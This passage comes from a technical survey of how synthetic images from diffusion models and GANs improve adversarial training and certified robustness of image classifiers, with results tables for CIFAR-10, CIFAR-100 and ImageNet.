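where the remaining letters are constants fitted to the results of many training runs. The last term doesn't shrink with more images or a larger network, so it plays the same role as the shift term in the mixture bounds.

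Bartoldson and colleagues used seven sets of synthetic images with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54. They fitted the formula without two of the sets, then checked its predictions on those two. But five of the seven sets came from the same diffusion model with different numbers of steps. The other two generators had FIDs of 1.65 and 1.76, close to that model's best of 1.82. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that FID can compare very different generators.

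Related work has also found FID to be an unreliable guide. *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* (2025) found that lowering the FID of added images doesn't necessarily improve a classifier's ordinary performance. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) studied purification, which uses a diffusion model to try to remove an attack from an image before classification. Purification brought attacked images closer to clean ones by FID, but a lower FID didn't consistently mean higher robustness.

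*On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs* (2022) proposed R-FID, which computes FID with an adversarially trained Inception-v3 to make the metric harder to manipulate and more sensitive to visible image quality. Like ARC, R-FID relies on a network that resists small perturbations.

### Selecting individual images

A discriminator can also rate individual images. Sehwag and colleagues gave each DDPM image a "synthetic score" based on how confidently an adversarially trained discriminator recognized it as synthetic after an attack of up to 0.25/255. Images with low scores are the hardest to tell from real ones.

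They sorted six million images by score, divided them into ten equal groups and trained a ResNet-18 on each group together with the real images. Robust accuracy differed by up to 4 points between the groups with the lowest and highest scores. But when they selected the best 10 million of 15 million images, the gain over a random 10 million was much smaller:

| Attack | Network | Random images (%) | Selected images (%) |
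|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | ResNet-18 | 55.6 | 55.7 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | WRN-34-10 | 60.3 | 60.6 |
| $\ell_2$ | ResNet-18 | 74.0 | 74.4 |
| $\ell_2$ | WRN-34-10 | 77.1 | 77.8 |

This isn't surprising, because a random selection already consists mostly of the same images. About two thirds of it would also pass the test.

Filtering out doubtful labels had a similarly small effect. When Sehwag and colleagues discarded images on which two classifiers disagreed and both were less than 90% confident, robust accuracy rose by 0.1 points.

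Choosing images one at a time also does not account for the mix of images in the set. The cwd depends on whether the proxy covers all kinds of real image in the right proportions, and choosing only the most realistic images could leave some kinds out.

*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) selects synthetic CIFAR-10 images as a set, to test whether models reveal their training data. It first removes an image if a group of classifiers assigns it to the wrong class with a probability above 0.9. It then picks 5,000 images per class, favouring those that resemble real images not yet covered and differ from those already chosen. Quotas keep the mix of easy, ambiguous and difficult images close to that of the real training set. Selecting images as a set is much closer to what the cwd measures than scoring each image separately, though the paper's purpose isn't robustness.

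*Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* instead selects which real images to imitate. It groups the training images by a network's outputs early in training, finds those the network is slow to learn, and generates synthetic versions of only those. According to the paper, earlier approaches typically needed 10 to 30 times as many synthetic images as there were originals. The method is meant to improve ordinary accuracy. The images worth imitating could be different for adversarial training, where networks learn much more slowly.

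Recent work on adversarial training hasn't widely adopted such methods. Huang and colleagues still used the CIFAR-10 images that Wang and colleagues had released three years earlier, in sets of 1, 20 and 50 million.

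## Adversarial training with synthetic images: measured results

Among classifiers trained without outside data, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 57% in 2020 to more than 70% after researchers began adding synthetic images to adversarial training. Networks also got larger and training got longer over the same period, so the synthetic images account for only part of the increase. When the network is kept the same, images from diffusion models have added between 6 and 13 points. Gains on ImageNet were tiny at first, but recent experiments have found 3 to 5 points.

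### The usual recipe

Most of the experiments follow the same steps:

1. Sample synthetic images from a generator, usually a million or more.
2. Label them. If the generator takes a class as an input, that class is the label. Otherwise an ordinary classifier, trained on real images without attacks, assigns pseudo-labels.
3. Fill each batch with fixed shares of real and synthetic images.
4. Attack the images in the batch, typically with ten PGD steps, and update the network.
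5. Test the finished network on real images with AutoAttack.

The training loss is usually TRADES, the sum of the ordinary loss on the unperturbed image and a penalty that applies if an attack can change the network's output. The penalty doesn't involve the label, so a wrong pseudo-label affects only the ordinary loss. Many researchers also keep a running average of the network's weights during training and test the averaged network.

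The networks are often wide residual networks. A WRN-28-10 has 28 layers, each ten times the standard width, and 36 million weights. A WRN-70-16 has 267 million weights.

Generating the images can take a lot of computing time. Sehwag and colleagues needed about 24 hours on four graphics cards to sample a million CIFAR-10 images from DDPM, an early diffusion model. At the speed they report for 64×64-pixel ImageNet images, a million would have taken 11 days. But other researchers can reuse the images once they are released.

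### The first results

Sehwag and colleagues called their version of the recipe PORT and tested it on five data sets. The table shows robust accuracy in percent at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, or 2/255 for ImageNet. The synthetic images come from diffusion models, except those for AFHQ, which come from a GAN.

| Data set | Real images | Synthetic images | Real only | With synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
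| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10 million | 53.1 | 60.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 1 million | 27.8 | 31.2 |
| CelebA (human faces) | 120,000 | 1 million | 60.2 | 63.4 |
| AFHQ (animal faces) | 15,000 | 300,000 | 84.3 | 86.5 |
| ImageNet, 64×64 pixels | 1.2 million | 400,000 | 28.1 | 28.4 |

The CIFAR-10 results are for a WRN-34-10. Its clean accuracy also rose, from 84.9% to 87.0%, although methods that make a network more robust often lower its clean accuracy. A small ResNet-18 trained with synthetic images reached 55.7% robust accuracy, compared with 53.4% for an earlier network that had 16 times as many weights but was trained without synthetic images.

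Half of each batch was synthetic, which doubled the training time. Training for twice as long on real images alone would probably not have given the same gain, because of robust overfitting. On CIFAR-100, PORT's 3.4-point gain was over a fairly weak baseline, and its lead over the best earlier method at the same clean accuracy was 1.2 points.

On CIFAR-10, Sehwag and colleagues found that adding StyleGAN images lowered a WRN-34-10's robust accuracy from 53.1% to 52.5%. They had chosen their real-data share of 0.4 using DDPM images. When Gowal and colleagues tuned the share separately for each generator, images from a similar GAN, StyleGAN2, improved a WRN-28-10 by 3.7 points. The loss in the earlier experiment may therefore have come from giving the GAN images too much weight.

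The real-data share of 0.4 may also have been too low for ImageNet. Real images made up 75% of the combined data set, and the sampling-error calculation for mixtures puts the best share above 0.75. At a share of 0.4, each synthetic image counts 4.5 times as much as a real one. Sehwag and colleagues mention no other setting.

*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, which appeared at about the same time, reports that a million DDPM images raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-70-16 on CIFAR-10 from 57.1% to 63.6%. Gowal and colleagues' paper is a revised version of part of this work, and many of the accuracies in the two papers agree to two decimals, so the papers should count as one experiment.

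In the revised paper, Gowal and colleagues also trained the same network for much longer, using 100 million DDPM images over 2,000 epochs. It reached 66.1%, just above the 65.9% of the best RobustBench entry at the time, which had used extra photographs. A WRN-28-10 also gained 4.1 points on SVHN and 2.5 on CIFAR-100 when trained with a million images from a diffusion model fitted to each data set's training set.

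### Varying the real-data share

If synthetic data reduce sampling error but introduce a shift, the best share of real data, $p$, should often lie between 0 and 1. Both groups tested this on CIFAR-10 by training networks at many values of $p$.

Sehwag and colleagues tried ten values with a ResNet-18 and DDPM images. Clean and robust accuracy were both highest at $p=0.4$.

Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 using a million images from each of several generators. Real images alone gave a robust accuracy of 54.4%, DDPM images alone gave 58.4%, and the best mixture of real and DDPM images gave 60.7%. For BigGAN, an older GAN, synthetic images alone gave only 43.3%, but the best mixture with real images gave 56.0%. The best mixture gave 58.2% with StyleGAN2 and 55.5% with a variational autoencoder.

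These results support the predicted optimum between the two extremes. The optimum also seems to lie well above the real images' share of the data, as the sampling-error calculation predicts. Sehwag and colleagues used $p=0.4$ in their main CIFAR-10 runs, where real images made up 0.5% of the data. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* used a default of $p=0.3$ in its million-image runs, where real images made up 4.8%. The best $p$ differed between generators. It was 0.8 for the blurry images from a simple Gaussian generator, which makes sense because they are a poor proxy for real images.

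The BigGAN result fits the squared-error calculation better than the simplest bound, which adds the sampling error to the shift. BigGAN images alone did 11 points worse than real images alone. If the bound's two terms were the actual losses, a shift that large would make real images alone the best choice, but the best mixture beat them by about 1.5 points. In the squared-error calculation, the two kinds of error can partly cancel, so some mixture helps however poor the proxy is.

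The shift was easy to see when Gowal and colleagues tested the networks trained without real images on both real images and new ones from the same generator. With DDPM, robust accuracy was 5.7 points higher on the synthetic images than on the real ones, and with BigGAN it was 51.6 points higher, at about 95%. Some of BigGAN's gap may come from how the researchers selected its images. They sampled five million and kept the million that an ordinary classifier scored highest, which were probably the easier ones. They didn't filter the DDPM images this way.

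#### What else changes with the share

Changing $p$ in these experiments changes the number of different training images as well as their distribution. At $p=1$ a network trains on only 50,000 different images, while at any lower $p$ it can train on a million or more. The curves therefore don't compare equal numbers of real and synthetic images.

Gowal and colleagues varied the share of real images in each batch, $p$, which also changed how often each image was repeated. They describe training as the equivalent of 400 passes through CIFAR-10, or 20 million image views. Training uses each real image 400 times at $p=1$, but at $p=0.3$ it uses each real image 120 times and each synthetic image 14 times. Fewer repetitions could reduce robust overfitting even if the synthetic images were not especially informative.

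Sehwag and colleagues instead varied the weights of real and synthetic images in the loss. If they kept half of every batch real, as in their main experiments, the network saw each real image equally often whatever the weights. The best weight was still between 0 and 1, so repetition of real images probably isn't the whole explanation.

A higher $p$ also means fewer wrong labels, since the real images have true labels and the DDPM images have pseudo-labels, and this may account for some of the benefit of including real images. Each group used only one network size for its sweep, so we can't tell from these results whether the best share depends on network size. It might, because Gowal and colleagues found in another experiment that larger networks were less affected by a poor proxy.

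### Gains from augmentation and extra photographs

CutMix, an augmentation method that replaces a rectangle of one training image with a piece of another, can achieve almost half of the gain from DDPM images with less compute and no generator. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, it raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 from 54.4% to 57.5%. It worked when combined with averaging the network's weights, although earlier studies had found such augmentation useless for adversarial training.

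The paper's explanation is that averaging works best when the network's robustness stays about the same late in training. With ordinary cropping and flipping, robust accuracy falls after the learning rate drops, so the average includes increasingly overfitted networks. CutMix prevents this decline.

The gains from CutMix and DDPM images aren't additive. With both, the WRN-28-10 reached 60.7%, the same as with DDPM images alone. Adding CutMix to the DDPM images improved the larger WRN-70-16 from 63.6% to 64.2%. Both methods may reduce much of the same overfitting, and only the larger network may have enough capacity to benefit from combining them.

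CutMix images remain close to the originals. The researchers took 10,000 images of each kind and found each one's nearest neighbour among training images, test images and other images of the same kind, measuring distance with a network's features instead of pixels. The nearest neighbour was a training image for 84% of CutMix images and a test image for only 4%. For DDPM images the figures were 22% and 20%, so the generator wasn't just producing variations on its training images.

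Extra photographs were more useful than DDPM images. Adding 500,000 photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images gave 63.1% for the WRN-28-10 and 65.9% for the WRN-70-16, over 2 points higher than the results with a million DDPM images. This isn't surprising, because the photographs contain information that the training set lacks.

### Better generators and more images

Wang and colleagues showed in 2023 that a better generator could remove this disadvantage. They replaced DDPM with EDM, a newer diffusion model also trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images. The table compares robust accuracy in percent for two network sizes. The EDM results are from Wang and colleagues, as listed by Huang and colleagues.

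| Added images | Epochs | WRN-28-10 | WRN-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 54.4 | 57.2 |
| 1 million from DDPM | 400 or 800 | 60.7 | 63.6 |
| 500,000 photographs | 800 | 63.1 | 65.9 |
| 100 million from DDPM | 2,000 | 63.4 | 66.1 |
| 1 million from EDM | 400 | 63.4 | |
| 1 million from EDM | 800 | 64.0 | |
| 20 million from EDM | 2,400 | 67.3 | |
| 50 million from EDM | 2,000 | | 70.7 |

The two papers that report the result for a million DDPM images disagree on the training length. Depending on which is right, switching to EDM improved the WRN-28-10 by 2.6 or 3.2 points. Better labels account for some of this gain, but the version of EDM whose images need pseudo-labels still beat DDPM by 1.8 points.

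At the scales compared here, the quality of the generator mattered more than the number of images. A million EDM images were as useful as 100 million DDPM images, and the network needed a fifth of the training. In the longest runs, of 2,000 epochs, a WRN-70-16 was 4.6 points more robust with 50 million EDM images than with 100 million DDPM images.

The effect of the number of images is harder to isolate because the number of epochs changed too. For the WRN-28-10, going from 1 million to 20 million EDM images and from 800 to 2,400 epochs added 3.3 points. With 1 million images, doubling the epochs from 400 to 800 had added only 0.6 points. Most of the 3.3 points may therefore come from the extra images, but checking this would require a run of 2,400 epochs with 1 million images.

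Training for thousands of epochs is useful here because the synthetic images prevent robust overfitting. Larger synthetic data sets and longer training make each other more effective, so adding up separate contributions from the two would be misleading.

Clean accuracy also rose. Huang and colleagues list 91.1% for the WRN-28-10 with a million EDM images and 92.4% with 20 million, compared with 86.0% with a million DDPM images. On CIFAR-100, the same kind of network reached a robust accuracy of 35.7% with a million EDM images, compared with about 31% with DDPM images and 29% without synthetic images.

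#### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson and colleagues give a formula for the test loss that includes the network's size, the number of synthetic images and the images' FID. They used their results to choose more efficient combinations of these factors, and found that earlier record-setting networks had used more computation than their level of robustness required. Their best network reached about 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

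Their formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, however much computation is used for training. In a small experiment, they asked people to classify attacked images that had fooled their best network. They estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some attacks had changed the images so much that the original labels no longer fitted. This contradicts the usual assumption that attacks within a budget of 8/255 never change the correct label. If they are right, part of the remaining robust error on CIFAR-10 comes from the benchmark itself, and better proxy data can't remove it.

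The 90% figure is extrapolated well beyond the networks that were trained, so it is much less certain than the 74% figure. A different architecture or training method could also follow a different curve.

### Using the generator's internal features

A classifier trained only on a diffusion model's samples misses some of what the model has learned about images. Huang and colleagues therefore trained a classifier using the diffusion model's internal features as well as its images.

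During training, they add a little noise to an image and pass it through the frozen diffusion model, recording the activations in one of its middle layers. The classifier processes an attacked version of the same image. A small extra network converts the classifier's features into the same form as the diffusion model's, and training rewards the two for being similar:

$$L=L_{\mathrm{adv}}-\lambda\,\mathrm{sim}\big(g(h_{\mathrm{clf}}(x+\delta)),\,h_{\mathrm{diff}}(x)\big).$$

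Here $h_{\mathrm{clf}}$ and $h_{\mathrm{diff}}$ are the two sets of features, $g$ is the extra network, and sim is the cosine similarity. The weight $\lambda$ was 1.2. The method adds about 4% to the training time on CIFAR-10. The finished classifier needs neither the diffusion model nor the extra network, so it runs as fast as before.

The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. ViT-B/2 is a vision transformer.

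| Network | Synthetic images | Without features | With features |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | None | 55.3 | 57.7 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 63.4 | 64.1 |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 67.3 | 67.9 |
| ViT-B/2 | 20 million | 66.4 | 67.7 |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 71.3 | 72.0 |

The features helped in every case, but the gain was largest without synthetic images, probably because the classifier already learns some of what the features contain from those images. The features alone gave a much smaller gain than a million EDM images.

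The ViT-B/2 gained 4.9 points when the number of images rose from 20 million to 50 million, but its training also increased from 500 to 2,000 epochs, so we can't determine how much of the gain came from the extra images. With 20 million images, the WRN-28-10 did better than the ViT-B/2, but it trained for almost five times as many epochs.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether any extra training signal would give the same benefit. They took part of the diffusion model's architecture, trained it as an ordinary classifier on noisy images, and used its features in place of the diffusion model's. Robust accuracy was 62.6% with the classifier's features, 64.1% with the diffusion model's, and 63.4% with neither. On ImageNet, features from three popular pretrained networks made training collapse, even with a much smaller $\lambda$. The benefit seems to depend on something the diffusion model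 learns by generating images.

Huang and colleagues' analysis also suggests another reason why synthetic images help. They measured how many principal components of a network's features were needed to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. The number was 14 for a network trained on real images and 11 for one trained on both real and synthetic images. They suggest a link with an earlier finding that diffusion images are easier to classify than real ones, and propose that image quality may not be the main reason for the gains.

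A difference of three components is weak evidence for this. The large improvement from DDPM to EDM shows that the choice of generator matters a lot, but EDM's images could be better for training without being more realistic. Nobody seems to have tested this by comparing generators whose images are equally realistic but differ in how easy they are to classify.

### Results on ImageNet

ImageNet has over a million labelled training images, so sampling error should be less of a problem than on CIFAR-10. The table compares robust accuracy in percent at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. The ResNet results come from Gowal and colleagues and the others from Huang and colleagues.

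| Network | Synthetic images | Real only | With synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5 million | 42.6 | 42.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 5 million | 44.4 | 45.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 4 million | 51.6 | 54.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 49.4 | 54.3 |

Gowal and colleagues used 80% real images, a much higher share than is usual for CIFAR-10. This fits the theory, because a larger real sample has less sampling error, which makes a proxy less necessary.

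The gains in the newer experiments are several times larger, even though Huang and colleagues used slightly fewer synthetic images. Network size can't explain much of this, because ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-B aren't much larger than ResNet-152. The newer experiments used a better generator, different architectures and a different training loss. They also started from DINOv3, a network pretrained on a huge collection of unlabelled images, and trained it for 100 epochs on ImageNet. Any of these differences could have contributed.

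Pretraining mattered more than the synthetic images. A ViT-B/16 reached 48.1% when it started from random weights and 54.9% when it started from DINOv3. This 6.8-point gain is about twice the 3.3 points that synthetic images added to the pretrained network.

The diffusion model's features improved these networks further, to 55.5% for ViT-B/16 and 56.4% for ConvNeXt-B. Together, the diffusion model's images and features improved ConvNeXt-B by 7 points.

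### Outside data and the standing of the best methods

In these experiments, the generators for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN learned only from the classifier's training images, so the gains on those data sets come from using the same images more effectively. Gowal and colleagues also raised robust accuracy on TinyImageNet from 21.6% to 26.7%, but their generator had learned from all of ImageNet. Such extra data probably accounted for most of the gain in Wang and colleagues' experiments on TinyImageNet.

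Outside data can also enter through the labels or the starting weights. Sehwag and colleagues avoided one accurate labeller because it had been trained on ImageNet before CIFAR-10. Huang and colleagues started their ImageNet networks from DINOv3, which brought in outside data, so their results shouldn't be ranked with results from ImageNet alone.

For their CIFAR-10 classifier, Huang and colleagues tried using features from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general image generator trained on a far larger collection. These features raised robust accuracy from 63.4% to 63.6%, while features from the model fitted to CIFAR-10 raised it to 64.1%. For this purpose, a close match to the real distribution apparently mattered more than training on a broader range of images.

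In 2021, networks trained with outside photographs had a clear advantage on RobustBench. Gowal and colleagues report that the five best CIFAR-10 entries with outside data had robust accuracies between 59.6% and 65.9%, compared with 53.7% to 57.1% for the five best without it. Networks trained with images from generators fitted to CIFAR-10 have since overtaken both groups. The strongest in Huang and colleagues' comparison are a WRN-70-16 at 70.7%, a modified version of it at 71.1%, and the ViT-B/2 at 71.3%, or 72.0% with diffusion features. Bartoldson and colleagues' network, also trained with diffusion images, reached 74%.

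The recent networks trained on up to 50 million synthetic images, while the earlier ones typically had 500,000 photographs, so these results don't show that synthetic images are better than photographs in general. A fair test would use equal numbers of each, with the same network and training length.

RobustBench excludes defences that rely on randomness or run an optimization procedure when classifying an image, because attacks tailored to such defences often break them. Huang and colleagues give the example of a defence that classifies images directly from a frozen diffusion model's features. Its reported AutoAttack accuracy was 46.0%, but an attack that averaged over the model's random noise reduced it to 17.3%.

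## Certified robustness of classifiers trained on synthetic data

Unlike the transport bound, a certificate doesn't depend on how close the proxy is to the real distribution. A poor proxy can leave a classifier with small radii or wrong labels on real inputs, but the radii remain valid. Someone using the classifier can therefore compute a radius for every real input without knowing its true label. Measuring certified accuracy requires labelled real inputs, but a moderate number is enough. If a classifier has 70% certified accuracy on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, its certified accuracy on the whole real distribution is within about 0.9 percentage points of that, with 95% confidence.

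### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into one that we can certify. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of an input, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, runs the original classifier on them and returns the most common label. If the original classifier gives the top class with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$, the certified $\ell_2$ radius is

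$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain the formula in the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*. For any original classifier, the noise ensures that $\Phi^{-1}$ of each class's probability changes by at most $r/\sigma$ when the input moves by $r$. An attacker can therefore lower the top class's value and raise the runner-up's by at most $r/\sigma$ each, so the two values can't meet until $r$ reaches $R$.

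Suppose that $\sigma=0.25$ and the original classifier labels 95% of the noisy copies "cat" and 5% "dog". The two values of $\Phi^{-1}$ are 1.645 and $-1.645$, so the radius is $0.25\times1.645$, or about 0.41. For a radius of 110/255, about 0.43, the classifier would have to label 95.8% of the copies "cat". With $\sigma=0.5$, it would only have to label 81% of them "cat", but the copies would be much noisier.

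Researchers must estimate the probabilities from a finite number of noisy copies, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, say this chance is typically set to 0.1%. They add that smoothing is so slow that researchers usually test it on only 1% of the ImageNet validation images.

Sehwag and colleagues used smoothing to test whether synthetic images also improve certified accuracy. Their training loss for this rewards the right label on the unperturbed image and penalizes any difference between the network's outputs on that image and on a noisy copy, so it requires no attack. As in their adversarial training, they minimized a weighted sum of this loss on real and synthetic images.

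On CIFAR-10, at an $\ell_2$ budget of 110/255, the baseline had a certified accuracy of 58.6%. Adding 500,000 extra photographs raised it to 63.8%, and adding 10 million synthetic images raised it to 66.2%. The 7.6-point gain from synthetic images is almost the same as in the paper's adversarial training experiments. Because there were twenty times as many synthetic images as extra photographs, the comparison doesn't show that synthetic images are better.

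### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

The other main method limits how fast the network's outputs can change. Let $F_1,\dots,F_C$ be the outputs for the $C$ classes, $y$ the class with the largest output, and $L$ the network's Lipschitz constant in the $\ell_2$ norm. The certified radius is then

$$R=\frac{F_y(x)-\max_{j\ne y}F_j(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

The numerator is the margin between the top two outputs. When the input moves by $r$, the output vector moves by at most $Lr$. The attacker does best by splitting this movement equally between lowering the top output and raising the runner-up, which shrinks the margin by at most $\sqrt2\,Lr$.

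With a Lipschitz constant of $L=1$ and top outputs of 0.50 and 0.30, the certified radius is $0.20/\sqrt2\approx0.141$, or 36/255. Research on these networks usually uses this $\ell_2$ perturbation limit, which is much smaller than the 0.5 used for adversarial training. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the difference between the top two outputs is divided by $2L$ instead of $\sqrt2L$, with $L$ measured in the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

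A large margin doesn't guarantee a useful certified radius if $L$ is large or unknown. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have $L\le1$ had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

The usual way to build such a network is to give every layer a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, for example by keeping its weight matrix orthogonal. The whole network's constant is at most the product of the layers' constants, so it is also at most 1. Training then has to produce large margins under this restriction. Computing the certificate takes a single run of the network and involves no sampling error, but this method often certifies fewer images than smoothing does. At a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, Hu, Leino and colleagues certified 52.2% of images with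 such a network, while the best smoothing method in their comparison certified 65.5%.

These certificates still depend on correct software. Brau and colleagues describe flaws in one method's reference code that let it certify 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though adversarial examples existed within that radius. They also warn that a common way of estimating $L$ approaches the true value from below, so stopping the calculation early makes the radii too large.

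### The first results for Lipschitz networks

Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2024) tested four architectures in *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, the final version of *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*. They filled 70% of each batch with EDM images that Wang and colleagues had released. Every epoch still had 50,000 images in total, so the synthetic data didn't increase the training time.

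The table shows certified accuracy in percent. The CIFAR-10 figures are the best over the model sizes and training lengths they tried.

| Network | Budget | CIFAR-10, real only | CIFAR-10, with synthetic | CIFAR-100, real only | CIFAR-100, with synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$-dist Net | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 34.3 | 37.5 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| SortNet | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 39.7 | 41.8 | 9.2 | 17.3 |
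| LOT | $\ell_2$, 36/255 | 64.5 | 69.1 | 32.9 | 36.6 |
| GloroNet | $\ell_2$, 36/255 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 36.4 | 38.9 |

The largest gain Altstidl and colleagues report on CIFAR-10, 5.28 points, is for SortNet without dropout, a technique that reduces overfitting by switching off parts of the network at random during training. Without synthetic images, SortNet does better with dropout, and the gain over that stronger baseline is only about 2 points. The large CIFAR-100 gain for SortNet may have the same cause, since both runs left out dropout. They trained each configuration only once, and they say that changing the random seed alone can change certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point.

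Training on the synthetic images helped LOT classify more test images correctly, while its certified radii stayed about the same. SortNet's clean accuracy fell slightly, but its radii grew on both correctly classified and misclassified images.

Synthetic images don't help every kind of certified training. They made the results much worse in initial experiments with convex bound propagation, which tracks the range of values that each layer can produce under attack. Altstidl and colleagues left that method out of their main study.

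#### The real-data share

Altstidl and colleagues varied the share of synthetic images for $\ell_\infty$-dist Net and a small LOT network to find the best mixture. Certified accuracy levelled off at about 70% synthetic images ($p=0.3$). Training on synthetic images alone gave higher accuracy than training on real images alone. It gave lower accuracy than the best mixture, but the drop was smaller than in adversarial training.

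Hu, Leino and colleagues also varied the share, using a larger network. The table shows their certified accuracy in percent at an $\ell_2$ budget of 36/255.

| Real-data share $p$ | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.2 | 39.0 |
| 0.5 | 76.5 | 48.5 |
| 0.33 | 77.1 | 49.2 |
| 0.25 | 78.1 | 50.1 |
| 0 | 75.4 | 47.6 |

The best mixture beat real images alone by 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.1 points on CIFAR-100. The experiments didn't test any share between 0 and 0.25, so the best share could be lower than 0.25.

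These experiments also separate the effect of the data from that of the architecture. An earlier network, already trained with synthetic images, reached 70.0% on CIFAR-10. Changes to the architecture raised this to 75.6%, and better use of synthetic data then raised it to 78.1%. Of the final 2.5-point gain, 0.5 came from a better generator, 0.4 from discarding the fifth of the images with the least certain labels, and 1.6 from lowering $p$ from 0.5 to 0.25.

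The classifier used to filter images had been pretrained on 940 million outside images, so these results aren't entirely free of outside data. Filtering had a larger effect on CIFAR-100, where it added about 1.2 points.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Two newer architectures have higher certified accuracy, and both gain several points from synthetic images. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced BRONet, which builds orthogonal layers more efficiently. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) replaced convolutions with simple shifts of the image features, which made it possible to train networks with up to two billion weights.

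The table shows certified accuracy in percent at two $\ell_2$ budgets. The LipNeXt figures are for a version with 256 million weights.

| Data set | Network | 36/255, real only | 36/255, with synthetic | 108/255, real only | 108/255, with synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 70.6 | 78.3 | 42.5 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 73.2 | 79.2 | 43.3 | 54.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 40.2 | 49.1 | 20.3 | 27.2 |
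| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 44.1 | 51.2 | 22.2 | 27.5 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 37.6 | 40.7 | 19.6 | 21.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the gain is larger at the larger budget, at about 12 points for both networks. Neither paper reports how much of the improvement comes from the data alone. For BRONet, some training settings also differed between the runs with and without synthetic images.

Lai and colleagues trained BRONet and an older network on the same mixture of real and synthetic images. On CIFAR-10, BRONet led by only 0.2 points at 36/255, so most of its 7.7-point gain there probably comes from the data. On ImageNet, BRONet led by 2.3 points, while adding 2 million synthetic images improved the result by 3.1 points. As in adversarial training, synthetic images helped less on ImageNet, which has far more real images.

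On ImageNet, a larger network can make up for the lack of synthetic images. The two-billion-weight LipNeXt, trained only on real images, reached 41.2% at 36/255. This is slightly more than BRONet reached with synthetic images, but LipNeXt has more than twenty times as many weights. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson don't report an ImageNet run that combines their largest network with synthetic data.

### Why certified accuracy improves

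Altstidl and colleagues attribute the gains to less overfitting. Certified accuracy rose most where synthetic images most reduced the gap between training and test accuracy. Hu, Leino and colleagues, by contrast, observe that Lipschitz networks tend to underfit. They argue that synthetic images are easier to classify, so the network wastes less of its limited capacity on outliers and borderline cases. Their evidence is that training accuracy rises faster on synthetic images, which shows that the images are easier to classify but not that their being easier causes the gain.

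Both explanations may be right for networks of different sizes. When Hu, Hu and Fredrikson enlarged LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million weights using only real CIFAR-10 images, certified accuracy at a perturbation budget of 108/255 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%, which they describe as robust overfitting. With synthetic images, a further increase to 512 million weights raised certified accuracy at every budget, to 81.7% at 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255.

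It is less clear how many synthetic images are worth adding. Brau and colleagues, citing Altstidl and colleagues, write that certified accuracy rises steadily with the number of synthetic images, but the cited experiments showed little improvement beyond a million. The certified accuracy of the $\ell_\infty$-dist Net fell slightly, from 37.5% with 1 million images to 37.0% with 10 million. In adversarial training, by contrast, Gowal and colleagues still saw gains beyond a million.

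In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) found that certified accuracy grows roughly with the logarithm of training set size. They suggest that the $n$th training example has a chance of about $1/n$ of being useful for a given test image, so each doubling of the training set adds about the same amount of accuracy. Brau and colleagues put the gain at about 5 points per doubling on CIFAR-10. At that rate, going from 50,000 to a million images would add more than 20 points, far more than Altstidl and colleagues measured. One possible reason is that their generator had learned only from the same 50,000 images.

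Altstidl and colleagues mention that the levelling off may also come from the data itself. Where classes overlap, or come within the attacker's reach of each other, no classifier can be both correct and robust on every input. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, estimate the resulting upper limit on certified accuracy and find that accuracy approaches a value below it as training samples increase. Such a limit must exist for CIFAR-10 too, but it can't explain why LOT stopped at 69%, because LipNeXt later reached 81.7% at the same budget. It is more likely that the networks themselves limited accuracy in those experiments.

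### Testing on synthetic inputs

If labelled real inputs are scarce, certified accuracy can be measured on synthetic ones. Each certificate would be valid for its own synthetic image, but the share of certified images would describe $\tilde D$, not $D$. This share would probably be higher than on real images, as was the robust accuracy that Gowal and colleagues measured on synthetic images.

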